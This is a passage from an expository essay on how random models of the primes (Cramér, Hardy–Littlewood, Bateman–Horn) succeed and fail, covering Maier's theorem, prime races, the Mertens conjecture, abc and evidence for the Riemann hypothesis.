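For n² + 1 the factors multiply to 1.37281. Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia (2018), in *The Bateman-Horn Conjecture*, report 34,900,213 primes of this form for n up to a billion, which is 1.37269 times the uncorrected estimate, so the prediction is off by less than 0.01%. Horn did the first tests on the ILLIAC, an early computer at the University of Illinois, using about 400 minutes to list 776 primes of the form p² + p + 1 with p itself prime.

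Mathematicians still test the conjecture when they need it for something else. *Counting conjugacy classes of subgroups of PSL_2(p)* (2024), a paper on symmetry groups, includes an estimate of 615,581 that is 0.188% too high. The percentage error is larger than for n² + 1, but the count is much smaller, and the error is only about one and a half times the square root of the count. The paper calls the conjecture's accuracy in all known applications strong evidence for it.

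The only proved case is a single linear polynomial, such as 10n + 7. *The distribution of prime values of random polynomials* (2025) proves that a version of the formula holds for almost all polynomials in a suitably large family. This makes it less likely that the correction for small primes is wrong in general, but the theorem allows exceptions, and n² + 1 could be one.

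## Finding where a random model fails

In 1985, Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's model, without correction, is wrong about the number of primes in longer stretches of numbers. Number theorists had thought the model needed correcting only for questions about numbers a short distance apart, such as twin primes, where divisibility matters. Over longer stretches, they expected the effects of divisibility to average out. According to Pintz, most people believed that the uncorrected model gave the right number of primes in such stretches and the right size for the largest gaps.

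### Maier's theorem

Primes near x have density 1/log x, so an interval that starts at x and has length (log x)^λ, with λ fixed, should contain about (log x)^(λ−1) primes. With λ = 3 and x = 10¹⁸, the interval has about 71,000 numbers and should contain about 1,700 primes. In Cramér's random set, if λ is above 2, the ratio of the actual count to the expected count tends to 1 with probability 1 as x grows. Maier proved that for the primes this ratio has no limit for any λ above 1. It exceeds some constant above 1 for arbitrarily large x, and falls below some constant under 1 for other arbitrarily large x.

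The random model fails because sieving by small primes leaves an uneven set. Striking out every number that has a prime factor up to a bound z leaves an average share of about 0.5615/log z, but the stretch just after 0 departs from this average. When z is a million, the survivors up to 10¹² are just the number 1 and the primes above a million, because any composite number up to 10¹² has a prime factor of at most a million. There are 37.6 billion of them, about 7% fewer than the 40.6 billion in an average stretch of that length. As z grows, the shortage in the first stretch of length z² approaches 11%. Some other lengths produce a surplus, such as about 1% at z^2.76.

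The same shortage or surplus of survivors recurs in the stretch after every multiple of Q, the product of all the primes up to z, because adding a multiple of Q to a number doesn't change its remainders on division by these primes. Every prime above z is a survivor, so one would expect a matching shortage or surplus of primes. Nobody can prove this for any given stretch. Maier instead averaged over many multiples of Q and used a theorem about primes in sequences of the form kQ + m to show that, on average, survivors are prime at the usual rate. Some of the stretches must therefore contain too few primes, or too many.

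No table would have revealed this, because Q is roughly e^z, and with z equal to a million, a stretch that starts at a multiple of Q starts at a number of more than 430,000 digits. But Pintz argues that mathematicians could have found it much earlier from theory. A. A. Buchstab had described the uneven survivors in 1937, and anyone who built divisibility into Cramér's model and then asked about short stretches would have arrived at Maier's result.

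The exceptions are also rare. Atle Selberg had shown that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the count agrees with the prediction for almost all x once the length grows faster than (log x)².

### A new constant for the largest gaps

In 1995 Andrew Granville changed the model to account for Maier's discovery. He removed every number with a prime factor up to a bound T, somewhat smaller than log x, and selected at random from the rest with a higher probability, to restore the overall density to 1/log x. In *Large gaps in sets of primes and other sequences I*, Ford (2018) briefly derives the effect of this change on the largest gaps.

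In Cramér's model, a stretch of length c(log x)² has no primes with probability x⁻ᶜ. In Granville's model, a stretch of that length that starts at a multiple of Q (now the product of the primes up to T) has only 0.89 times the usual number of candidates. Fewer numbers have to fail, so the probability rises to about x^(−0.89c). Multiples of Q are a tiny fraction of all numbers, but if T is a small enough fraction of log x, there are still nearly x of them, in the sense of x to a power just below 1. The expected number of empty stretches is then about x^(1−0.89c), which grows without limit as long as c is below 1/0.89. Gaps should therefore reach at least

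2e^(−γ) (log x)² ≈ 1.12 (log x)²

infinitely often, where Cramér's constant was 1. The number 1.12 is the same factor by which sieving up to √x overestimates the density of the primes.

This calculation shows why the plain model is more reliable for averages than for extremes. Multiples of Q barely affect an average over all starting points, but a record gap needs only one favourable place. The typical gap is such an average. In Cramér's model, the share of gaps at least λ times the average length tends to e^(−λ). Patrick Gallagher showed in 1976 that the primes behave the same way if the Hardy–Littlewood formula holds uniformly enough for longer patterns, because the formula's correction factors average to 1. So the plain model is probably right about typical gaps, though probably wrong about the longest.

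Banks and colleagues study the longest gaps in their own model, which deletes one random remainder for each prime up to the cut-off. They reduce this to a problem with no randomness, which is to find how few of y consecutive numbers can be left after we choose one remainder for each prime up to about √y and delete the numbers that have it. Deleting the multiples of each prime leaves about y/log y. Many number theorists believe that no choice leaves far fewer, and in that case the model predicts largest gaps of about 1.12(log x)². But the proved bounds allow gaps longer than this by a factor that grows slowly without limit. The largest gaps in the model would exceed every fixed multiple of (log x)² if there are "exceptional zeros", hypothetical zeros very close to 1 of certain relatives of the zeta function, but few people expect these to exist.

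The tables of gaps therefore played no part in lowering confidence in Cramér's constant. Daniel Shanks had strengthened the conjecture in 1964 by proposing that the largest gap up to x is always close to (log x)² for large x. The known gaps still appear to support him and Cramér. At the record gap of 1,132, a more precise form of Cramér's prediction, (log x)(log x − log log x), gives 1,105, whereas Granville's 1.12(log x)² gives about 1,380. But the comparison is unfair to Granville, because the subtracted term is large at this size and shrinks very slowly relative to (log x)². It still lowers Cramér's figure by 1% at x = 10²⁸¹. Ford listed working out the corresponding term for Granville's model as a future project.

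Nobody has refuted Cramér's conjecture, but its constant of 1 came from an assumption now known to fail in the sort of place where a record gap might occur. That is a good reason to give the constant 1 a low credence. It is a weaker reason to be confident in 1.12, because the puzzle about remainders is unsolved.

### More regular than independent draws

Pintz found a different fault that Granville's change does not fix. In Cramér's model, the squared error in the count of primes up to x is about x/log x on average. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the average for the actual primes is at most a constant times x/(log x)². Cramér proved this conditional bound in 1920, sixteen years before his paper on gaps.

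The primes are thus steadier than the model. At 10¹⁰ the model's standard deviation is 20,840, while Riemann's formula, which expresses the error as a sum of waves, implies a typical error of about 4,400. Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* explains the formula for general readers.

No adjustment of the probabilities will help. Suppose a model has N candidates, each independently prime with probability p. The expected count is Np, and the average squared error is Np(1 − p). Np has to equal the number of primes, about x/log x, so the squared error can be as small as x/(log x)² only if 1 − p is about 1/log x or less. Nearly every candidate would then have to be prime, so building the model would require a list of the primes.

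Cramér's model fails Pintz's test because it treats numbers as independent, like coin tosses, whereas sieving follows a regular pattern. For example, 7 divides exactly one of any seven consecutive numbers. Banks and colleagues' model keeps this regularity, and its members are not independent. But their bound on the variance of the count is of the same size as Cramér's variance, so the bound doesn't show that their model passes the test.

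The fault hardly affects the usual applications. Pintz notes that the discrepancy is numerically much smaller than Maier's, although it appears at all sizes, not just in rare stretches. If someone uses the model to argue that the error in the prime count is at most about √x, a smaller real error doesn't contradict that conclusion.

### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

Hardy and Littlewood's paper on the prime-pairs formula, published in 1923, also contains the conjecture that no stretch of y consecutive numbers beyond the start has more primes than the first y numbers. In symbols, for x and y of at least 2,

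π(x + y) − π(x) ≤ π(y).

Scientific American's *2 Plausible Things That Cannot Both Be True* explains the appeal of this inequality. There are 25 primes below 100, and primes become rarer after that, so it is hard to believe that any later stretch of 100 numbers contains more than 25.

In the early 1970s Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the inequality contradicts the prime k-tuples conjecture, which extends the twin prime conjecture to longer patterns. According to the k-tuples conjecture, every "admissible" pattern occurs infinitely often among the primes. *Some Results on a Conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood* (2019) defines these patterns as the ones whose numbers, for every prime p, leave at least one remainder on division by p unused. For example, 0, 2, 6 is admissible but 0, 2, 4 is not.

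Hensley and Richards needed an admissible pattern more crowded than the start of the number line. One way to find one is to look on both sides of zero. The hundred whole numbers from −49 to 50 include 15 primes and their 15 negatives, 30 in total, while the numbers from 1 to 100 include only 25 primes. The smallest primes have to be left out to keep the pattern admissible, and this loss outweighs the gain unless the stretch is long enough. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) describes such a pattern with 4,954 numbers. If primes fill this pattern at some large n, the inequality is false.

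*An Amazing Prime Heuristic* reports that most mathematicians think the inequality is false, rather than the k-tuples conjecture. The k-tuples conjecture predicts how often patterns of primes occur, and the actual counts agree with its predictions. The inequality is supported by verified cases and by the fact that primes become sparser, but neither is strong evidence here. The chance that all 4,954 numbers are prime is a constant divided by (log n)^4954, so we would expect a practical search to find no counterexample even if the inequality were false. The proved cases don't help either, because they don't cover the range where a counterexample is expected. *On the Second Hardy-Littlewood Conjecture* (Chahal, Elma and colleagues, 2025) extends the range in which the inequality is known to hold, but y must still be large enough relative to x, and the crowded patterns would occur where y is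 tiny compared with x.

The preference still involves a long extrapolation. Banks and colleagues cite extensive numerical support for the k-tuples formula in a few special cases, with patterns of two or three numbers, but nobody has tested it on a pattern of thousands. The belief extends from patterns of three numbers to one of 4,954 because the reasoning about remainders is the same for both, and because the conjecture lets n grow as large as necessary while the pattern stays fixed.

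### A small lead that lasts

In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes of the form 4n + 3 seem to outnumber those of the form 4n + 1. Up to 100,000 there are 4,808 of the first form and 4,783 of the second. This difference of 25 is unremarkable in itself, because assigning each of these primes to a form by flipping a fair coin would typically give a difference of about 98.

The form 4n + 3 keeps its lead for a surprisingly long time. Granville and Martin report that the form 4n + 1 first goes ahead at 26,861, loses the lead at once, and doesn't regain it until 616,841. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes hands infinitely often. In 1962 Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán conjectured that the form 4n + 3 nevertheless leads for a share of all x that tends to 100%. This is false, because the share does not converge. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak found a better measure,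 which gives each x a weight of 1/x, and concluded that the form 4n + 3 leads 99.59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a fair coin.

Their result assumes a generalized Riemann hypothesis and that no simple linear relation holds among the heights of the zeros. On the same assumptions, Li(x) exceeds π(x) 99.999973% of the time, and primes of the form 3n + 2 lead those of the form 3n + 1 99.9% of the time. The form 3n + 1 first takes the lead at 608,981,813,029. Fiorilli (2012), in *Highly biased prime number races*, shows on similar assumptions that for any percentage below 100, some race has one side leading more than that percentage of the time.

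The squares of primes explain the lead, just as they help to explain why Li(x) is usually too high. The number of primes plus half the number of their squares divides evenly between the two forms. The square of an odd prime always has the form 4n + 1, so fewer primes have that form. The resulting lead is about √x/log x, which is smaller than the random error of a coin-tossing model, so it would be hidden if the primes were as irregular as coin tosses. Chebyshev could see it in a table because the primes are more regular than that, as in Pintz's comparison.

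### The last digits of neighbouring primes

Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about equally often. *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes* (Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan, 2016) counts the pairs of last digits in consecutive primes, using the first hundred million primes. If each prime's last digit were independent of the previous one's, each of the 16 possible pairs would occur about 6.25 million times. The table gives the actual counts in millions.

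| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 7.43 | 7.50 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 7.50 |
| 7 | 6.37 | 6.76 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| 9 | 7.99 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 4.62 |

A prime has the same last digit as its predecessor only 18% of the time, rather than the 25% a random model predicts. Chance would shift the count for each pair of last digits by about 2,500, but the count for the pair 1, 1 falls short by about 650 times that. Chebyshev's bias can't be responsible, because it makes primes ending in 3 and 7 slightly more common than the others, yet the repeats 3, 3 and 7, 7 are the rarest.

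Part of the explanation is that after a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come before the next number ending in 1, and any of them may be prime. If numbers with these four endings were chosen independently at random, at the density of primes in this range, between 20% and 21% of consecutive pairs would repeat the last digit. *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) adds that the most common gap in such a range is 6, which leads from a last digit of 1 to a 7.

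The rest comes from the Hardy–Littlewood correction factors. To repeat its last digit, a prime must be followed by a gap of 10, 20, 30 and so on. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan added up the predicted number of pairs at each of these distances with no prime in between. They found that the factors for primes other than 2 and 5 fall slightly short of their average at distances divisible by 10, and that the total shortfall grows like the logarithm of the average gap. At other distances there is no such growth. For each repeated last digit, they arrive at a share of all pairs of about

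(1/16) × (1 − 1.5 log log x/log x − 0.34/log x).

For the first hundred million primes, this gives 4.81 million, above the actual 4.44 to 4.62 million. The full integral behind the simplified formula fits better. For pairs in which both primes leave remainder 1 on division by 3, the integral predicts 8.63 billion up to 10¹², and the actual number is 8.60 billion. Equal shares would give 9.40 billion. The derivation discards terms that involve three or more primes at once, relying on theorems about how such terms cancel on average. The close fit is a check on that step.

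If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is true, the expectation of equal shares is right in the limit, but it is a poor approximation at any size that computers can reach. Even at 10¹⁰⁰, repeats would be 3.7% rarer than equal shares imply. Averages over pairs are among the safest predictions of a random model, but even they need an estimate of how quickly the error shrinks.

Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan also conjecture that, when consecutive primes up to x are divided by 3 or 4, pairs with different remainders outnumber pairs with the same remainder for every x from 5 on. This resembles the belief that Li(x) always exceeds π(x), which failed because the oscillations in Li(x) − π(x) eventually outgrow its bias toward positive values. The new conjecture has better theoretical support, since its bias should outgrow the oscillating terms by a factor of roughly (log x)^(3/4) log log x.

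## Separating structure from randomness

Cramér's model went wrong where the primes had a regularity that his urns lacked, and adding that regularity usually repaired the prediction. Number theorists have generalized this approach by listing the structure they know about, such as divisibility by small primes, and treating everything else as random. They assume that there is no further "conspiracy", meaning a hidden regularity that would spoil the prediction.

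Terence Tao's lecture slides, *The dichotomy between structure*, apply the same rule outside number theory. For example, solutions to the complicated equations of physics should behave randomly once we account for conservation laws.

### Random with respect to which tests?

The primes are a fixed set, so they can at most be pseudorandom, meaning fully determined but able to pass a stated class of tests for randomness. A set can pass one class of tests and fail another. Tao gives a family of examples in *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes*. One member of this family is the set A of whole numbers n for which the fractional part of √2 × n² is at most 0.1. About one whole number in ten belongs to A. In the long run, knowing that n belongs to A doesn't help predict whether n + 2 does, and the same is true for any other fixed distance, so A passes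 every test that compares two numbers at a time.

It fails when we compare three. For every n,

√2 n² − 2√2 (n + 2)² + √2 (n + 4)² = 8√2 ≈ 11.31.

If n and n + 2 both belong to A, the first two fractional parts are at most 0.1, which forces the third to lie between 0.21 and 0.52, so n + 4 never belongs to A. If membership were random, n, n + 2 and n + 4 would all belong to A for about one n in a thousand.

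According to Tao's dichotomy, an object that fails such a test must correlate with something structured, in this case the sequence √2 × n². Which structures matter depends on the question. Counting evenly spaced triples at all distances together requires ruling out only correlations with simple waves, because surpluses at some distances offset shortages at others. Counting evenly spaced runs of four also requires ruling out correlations with quadratic patterns like the one in A.

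### Progressions of primes

In 2004 Ben Green and Tao proved that the primes contain arithmetic progressions, or evenly spaced runs, of every length. For example, 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 form a run of five. The Hardy–Littlewood formula had long predicted this, but the proof does not assume that the primes are random.

The separation of structure from randomness starts from Endre Szemerédi's 1975 theorem, which says that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains arithmetic progressions of every length. A random set that includes a share δ of all numbers has them because each possible progression of length k lies entirely in the set with probability δᵏ. A structured set has them because it nearly repeats itself. For sets in between, mathematicians split the set into a structured part and a pseudorandom part. They look for a structured pattern that correlates with the set,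 move it into the structured part and repeat. Each step uses up at least a fixed amount of a limited total, so the process stops. What remains is pseudorandom and hardly affects the number of progressions, and the structured part supplies enough of them.

Szemerédi's theorem does not apply directly to the primes, because their share of the whole numbers shrinks to zero. *The Green-Tao theorem* (2014) explains how the proof overcomes this in two steps. Green and Tao first extended Szemerédi's theorem to any set that makes up a positive share of a suitably pseudorandom set. They then constructed a pseudorandom set in which the primes have a positive share, made up roughly of "almost primes", which have no small prime factors and are much easier to analyse. Before constructing this set, they removed the obvious structure in the primes, such as the fact that nearly all of them are odd. Studying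 the numbers n for which 2n + 1 is prime (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and so on) removes this bias, and replacing 2 by a product of several small primes removes the others in the same way.

The proof did not require the primes themselves to pass the tests, because any unexpected structure in them would also have produced the progressions. The theorem therefore confirms a prediction of the random model without confirming the assumption behind it. When Tao wrote his survey, mathematicians had proved the predicted *number* of progressions only for lengths three and four. Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler later proved it for every length, which required showing that the primes lack the relevant structures.

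This argument does not work for twin primes, because a structured set may contain no two numbers a given distance apart. For example, the multiples of 3 contain arithmetic progressions of every length, but no two of them differ by 2.

Some predictions rest only on the lack of any reason for a pattern. Green (2007) gives the example of primes written in binary, as strings of 0s and 1s. The definition of a prime doesn't involve digits, so one would expect the number of 1s to be odd half the time. Christian Mauduit and Joël Rivat proved this prediction correct.

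### The Möbius function as coin flips

The Möbius function μ(n) is 1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if n is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if the square of a prime divides n. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. The Mertens function M(x) is the sum of μ(n) over all n up to x.

About 61% of whole numbers have a nonzero μ(n). If coin flips decided their signs, M(x) would typically be about 0.78√x in size, or 780 when x is a million. The actual value is 212. With probability 1, a sum of n coin flips repeatedly reaches about √(2n log log n) as n grows, but grows no faster, so for any positive ε it eventually stays below n^(1/2 + ε). The corresponding statement about M(x) is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis (*Some instructive mathematical errors*, 2021).

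But applying the rule to divisibility gives a different answer. If divisibility by each prime is independent of divisibility by the others, each prime p multiplies the average of μ(n) by (1 − 1/p)², and the product over all primes up to x is about (0.5615/log x)². At x = 10¹⁰ this gives a prediction of about 5.9 million for M(x). The coin-flip model gives a value of roughly 78,000, positive or negative, and the true value is −33,722. The divisibility prediction is wrong because large primes do not divide numbers independently, the same problem Pólya had to correct with his cut-off. "Treat the rest as random" is thus incomplete unless it specifies which events are independent.

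Coin flips also ignore the fact that μ(6) equals μ(2) × μ(3), and that the same holds for any two numbers with no common factor. A better model flips a coin only for each prime and multiplies the results. Adam Harper has proved that sums in this kind of model are typically a little smaller than √x. According to Scientific American, a group announced in summer 2025 that it could describe how the statistics change with scale. Random fractal measures describe large collections of numbers, unstructured randomness describes short intervals, and the group can calculate the mixture in between.

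### How the Mertens conjecture fell

In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured from numerical evidence that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1. Thomas Stieltjes had made the same conjecture in an 1885 letter. In the letter he also claimed to have proved that |M(x)| is at most some constant times √x, but nobody found a proof among his papers.

The conjecture has held in every computed case. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, reports the value of M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶. Apart from a few values of x below 33, |M(x)| stays under 0.571√x in that range.

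Under the coin-flip model, Mertens's conjecture is false with probability 1. At any given large x, the sum of the flips would exceed √x about one time in five, and this would happen for arbitrarily large x. But the model also predicts an early failure. The chance that the sum would stay within √x from 33 to 10¹⁶ is well under one in a million. Someone who judged only by the computed values would have preferred Mertens's conjecture to the model.

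The signs of μ(n) balance much more evenly than coin flips, because of the zeros of the zeta function. If the Riemann hypothesis is true and no zero is repeated, M(x)/√x is essentially a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros. The tallest wave has a height of only about 0.18, so the ratio is usually small. But the heights add up to infinity, so the ratio can exceed any bound if enough waves peak near the same x. *The Mertens conjecture* (te Riele, 2015) dates the first serious doubts about the conjecture to 1942, when Albert Ingham showed that this must happen unless the zeros satisfy exact linear relations. Pólya's conjecture would also have required such relations. *The distribution of the summatory function of the Möbius function* (Ng, 2018) reports very little numerical or theoretical evidence against them. Ingham's argument therefore also relied on there being no conspiracy among the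 zeros.

Odlyzko and te Riele removed that assumption in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985). Mertens's conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis, so they could assume both and look for a contradiction. They needed a value of log x at which many waves are near their peaks, and they searched for one efficiently using a recent algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They proved that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 for some x and falls below −1.009 for others. Hurst later improved these figures to 1.826 and −1.837.

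Nobody has found a specific counterexample to the Mertens conjecture. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, prove that the first lies below e raised to the power 1.96 × 10¹⁹, a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune had predicted an exponent of 5.15 × 10²³ by extrapolating from computed values of M(x). The exponent in the new bound is about 26,000 times smaller, which refutes their prediction and casts doubt on the growth rate it relied on.

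Mathematicians still disagree about how fast M(x) grows. *Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024) sets out two rival conjectures about its largest values, both of which imply that Mertens was wrong. One treats the terms of M(x) as actual coin flips and gives a constant times √(x log log x). The other, by Steven Gonek and Nathan Ng, starts from the waves and gives a constant times √x (log log log x)^(5/4), which is much smaller once x is large enough.

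### Counting solutions to equations

To predict whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers, one can count the candidates and multiply by the chance that each works. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. There are about N² pairs a and b up to N. Their sums aⁿ + bⁿ are around Nⁿ in size, where nth powers lie about Nⁿ⁻¹ apart. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of solutions of size about N is therefore

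N² / Nⁿ⁻¹ = N³⁻ⁿ.

For n = 2 this grows with N, and the equation does have infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². For n = 4 it is 1/N, which halves each time N doubles, so the total over all doublings is finite. We should then expect only finitely many solutions, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

Stuart Armstrong's *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct; so was Fermat's last theorem* uses a version of this argument. For given c and n, he puts the chance of a solution at about 1/(2cⁿ⁻²). Adding this up over every c from 2 and every n from 4 gives exactly 1/2, which is too large to give much confidence in the theorem. But Pomerance notes in *Computational Number Theory* that mathematicians had verified the theorem for all exponents up to four million before Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. For the remaining exponents the sum is below 10^(−1,200,000), so nearly all the reasonable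 doubt at that point was about the model, as with Goldbach's conjecture.

The count fails for n = 3, where it predicts a roughly constant number of solutions each time N doubles, and so infinitely many in total. Euler showed that there are none. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ describes an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve on which a line through two solutions usually produces a third. Such equations therefore tend to have either infinitely many solutions or very few. The similar equation a³ + b³ = 9c³ has infinitely many solutions without common factors, starting with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1. The count is a fair average over many cubic equations, but it can be wrong for a single equation such as Fermat's.

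Euler had conjectured more generally that at least n nth powers are needed to make another nth power. For n = 4 this rules out a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. There are about N³ triples and fourth powers lie about N³ apart, so the count again gives a constant for each doubling, and hence infinitely many solutions, thinly spread. Noam Elkies found the first in 1988 and proved that there are infinitely many. The smallest is

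95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The count therefore gives the same borderline prediction in both cases, but it is correct only for fourth powers. Elkies also used elliptic curves, so the kind of structure that prevents solutions for cubes helped to produce them for fourth powers. When the sum only just diverges, such structure can easily determine whether solutions exist.

Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam modeled all fourth and higher powers together. There are about x^(1/4) such powers up to x, so they replaced them with a random set that contains each number m with probability proportional to m^(−3/4). Pomerance shows that the chance of m being a sum of two members is then at most a constant times m^(−1/2). The chance that m is both such a sum and a member is at most a constant times m^(−5/4). These chances have a finite sum over all m, so the model predicts only finitely many cases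 in which two such powers add up to a third.

The equation x⁴ + y⁴ = z⁵ has infinitely many solutions. For example, multiplying 1 + 2⁴ = 17 by 17⁴ gives 17⁴ + 34⁴ = 17⁵, and any other starting pair gives a solution in the same way. The model did not account for the fact that a product of two fourth powers is again a fourth power. Pomerance fixes the prediction by requiring that the three numbers have no common factor. This loses no generality in Fermat's case, because a common factor can always be divided out. The revised argument extends to smaller exponents u, v and w, as long as 1/u + 1/v + 1/w is below 1. Pomerance lists ten known solutions, of which the largest is 43⁸ + 96,222³ = 30,042,907². Henri Darmon and Andrew Granville have proved that each choice of exponents allows only finitely many such solutions.

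### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is a similar prediction about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. The radical of a number is the product of the different primes that divide it, so 72 = 2³ × 3² has radical 6. In 3 + 125 = 128, the only primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical of their product is 30, which is much smaller than 128. The conjecture is that such cases are rare. For every ε > 0, only finitely many triples a + b = c without common factors have the radical of abc less than c^(1 − ε).

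Tao derives it by choosing the radicals first:

1. Take numbers up to N and choose a radical for each of a, b and c, with the product of the three at most about N^0.9. There are roughly N^0.9 ways to do this.
2. Choose a, b and c with those radicals. This adds little, because few numbers share a radical. Only 110 numbers up to a million have radical 6, and in general the count grows more slowly than any power of N.
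3. If nothing links c to a + b, the two are equal with a probability of about 1/N.

The expected number of triples is therefore about N^(−0.1). Each doubling of N multiplies this by 0.93, so the total over all doublings is finite. Replacing 0.9 with any other exponent below 1 gives the same conclusion. The polynomial version of the conjecture has a short proof, which supports the whole-number version by analogy. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof for whole numbers in 2012, but Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a fundamental flaw in it in 2018.

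### How does anyone know that there is no further structure?

Pomerance raises this question himself and shows why it is hard to dismiss. The derivation for three numbers seems to work equally well for four, provided that no two of them share a factor above 2. It then predicts that the radical of the product can be much smaller than the largest number in only finitely many cases. But for every x,

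(x + 1)⁵ = (x − 1)⁵ + 10(x² + 1)² − 8.

Setting x = 10 gives 161,051 = 59,049 + 102,010 − 8, where the radical of the product is only 33,330. For each of the infinitely many x where x + 1 is a power of 11, the largest term is (x + 1)⁵, while the radical is at most 110(x + 1)³. No one could have predicted the identity, which Granville suggested to Pomerance, from the counting argument. Granville now conjectures that, for each ε, all the exceptions come from finitely many identities of this kind.

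"No further structure" can therefore mean only that nobody has found any. Armstrong accepts this when he discusses Goldbach's conjecture, which he reads as the claim that the primes are typical of sets with their density. If the conjecture holds up to 1,000, his formula gives it a 99.6% chance of always holding. When a reader applied the formula starting from the smallest even numbers, the chance was about 10⁻¹⁵. The model made a counterexample among the small cases almost certain, but they all satisfy the conjecture.

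Armstrong also wrote that Wiles had proved an absence of structure. A commenter objected that Wiles had proved a very rigid structure, a correspondence between elliptic curves and functions called modular forms, which rules out solutions to Fermat's equation. The objection bears on an argument Freeman Dyson made in 2005. Dyson said he believed that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. If the digits are random, the chance of an exception is less than one in a billion. He concluded that the statement must also be unprovable, since a proof would need some non-random property of the digits. But Fermat's last theorem had seemed just as much a matter of probability, and its proof relied on a structure that counting candidate solutions does not reveal.

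In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, who works on heuristic arguments, offered $500 for interesting cases in which a naive argument misleads and only a much more sophisticated one can correct it. He excluded equations that one can settle by factorizing, dividing out common factors or looking at remainders. The best example he had found was Chebyshev's bias.

Structure can make a count far more regular than chance would without changing the main prediction. For example, about half of all remainders on division by a prime p are left by square numbers, so about a quarter of neighbouring pairs should consist of two such remainders. For p = 1,000,003, coin flips would give about 250,000 of these pairs, with a typical error of about 560. The actual number is exactly 250,000, and for every prime the error is at most 5/4. Chebyshev's bias also leaves the main prediction unchanged. Structure of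 this sort is much less likely to break Goldbach's conjecture, which has a wide margin, than Mertens's, which was a claim about the error itself.

Defenders of the rule can also point to its record. It was right about progressions of primes, the binary digits of primes, Fermat's equation for n ≥ 4 and the failure of Mertens's conjecture. Most of its failures involved a borderline sum, an algebraic identity or a question about small fluctuations, and neither the twin prime conjecture nor Goldbach's is known to involve any of these. But the record makes the rule look more reliable than it is, because number theorists add to their list of known structures after each failure and then credit the rule with the corrected prediction. A fairer score would count only predictions made before anyone knew the answer, like the Hardy–Littlewood constant. It would also recognize that the proved predictions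 may not be typical of the unproved ones.

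## Weighing evidence that conflicts: the Riemann hypothesis and ranks of elliptic curves

Most number theorists believe the Riemann hypothesis, even though some have published reasons to doubt it. Experts still disagree about whether the rank of an elliptic curve can be arbitrarily large, and opinion has changed direction since 1950. In both cases specialists have to weigh computations, proved analogues and random models against each other.

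### Trillions of zeros

Riemann calculated only three to five of the zeros that his hypothesis places on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3 · 10¹²*, showed that the lowest 12,363,153,437,138, which are all those up to a height of 3 × 10¹² above the real axis, are on the line. They used interval arithmetic, which keeps track of every rounding error, because they doubted that earlier computations had controlled such errors properly. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, still gives this count as current.

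*The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey, calls such computations "overwhelming evidence". How much they should raise a credence depends on where one would expect an exception. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 and thinks that, if the hypothesis is false, the height of the lowest exception is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 20. Finding no exception at heights of up to 12 digits removes 60% of the probability that the hypothesis is false, so the credence rises to 0.71. If the range is instead 1 to 1,000 digits, the same computation raises the credence only to 0.503.

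There is some reason to expect exceptions very high up. The number of zeros up to height T follows a smooth formula with a small, irregular error. The leading term of a formula of Atle Selberg's gives this error a typical size of 0.41 at a height of 3 × 10¹², and that size doubles only at heights with about 295,000 digits. If zeros leave the line only where the error is unusually large, the heights that computers have searched are the least likely to contain exceptions.

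Tables of primes cannot make up for this. Trefethen estimates that a zero beyond the verified range with real part β would guarantee an error in Li(x) of only about 10⁻¹³ x^β/log x, for arbitrarily large x. If β is 0.6, this error does not reach the ordinary error of about √x/log x until x is near 10¹³⁰. Any table of primes would therefore look much the same whether or not such a zero exists. Trefethen firmly rejects the suggestion that the hypothesis is "99.9999999999% proved."

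### Support from outside the tables

Mathematicians have proved a close analogue of the hypothesis. It concerns the number of solutions that an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has among the remainders on division by a prime p. If the two sides matched at random, there would be about p solutions. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that the actual number differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 2,000 when p is 1,000,003. His bound is the Riemann hypothesis for a zeta function attached to the equation. André Weil extended the result to all curves, and Pierre Deligne to equations in more variables. Pólya thought the strength of an analogy depends on the hope that the two cases share a common ground, but nobody has found a way to carry these proofs over to the original zeta function.

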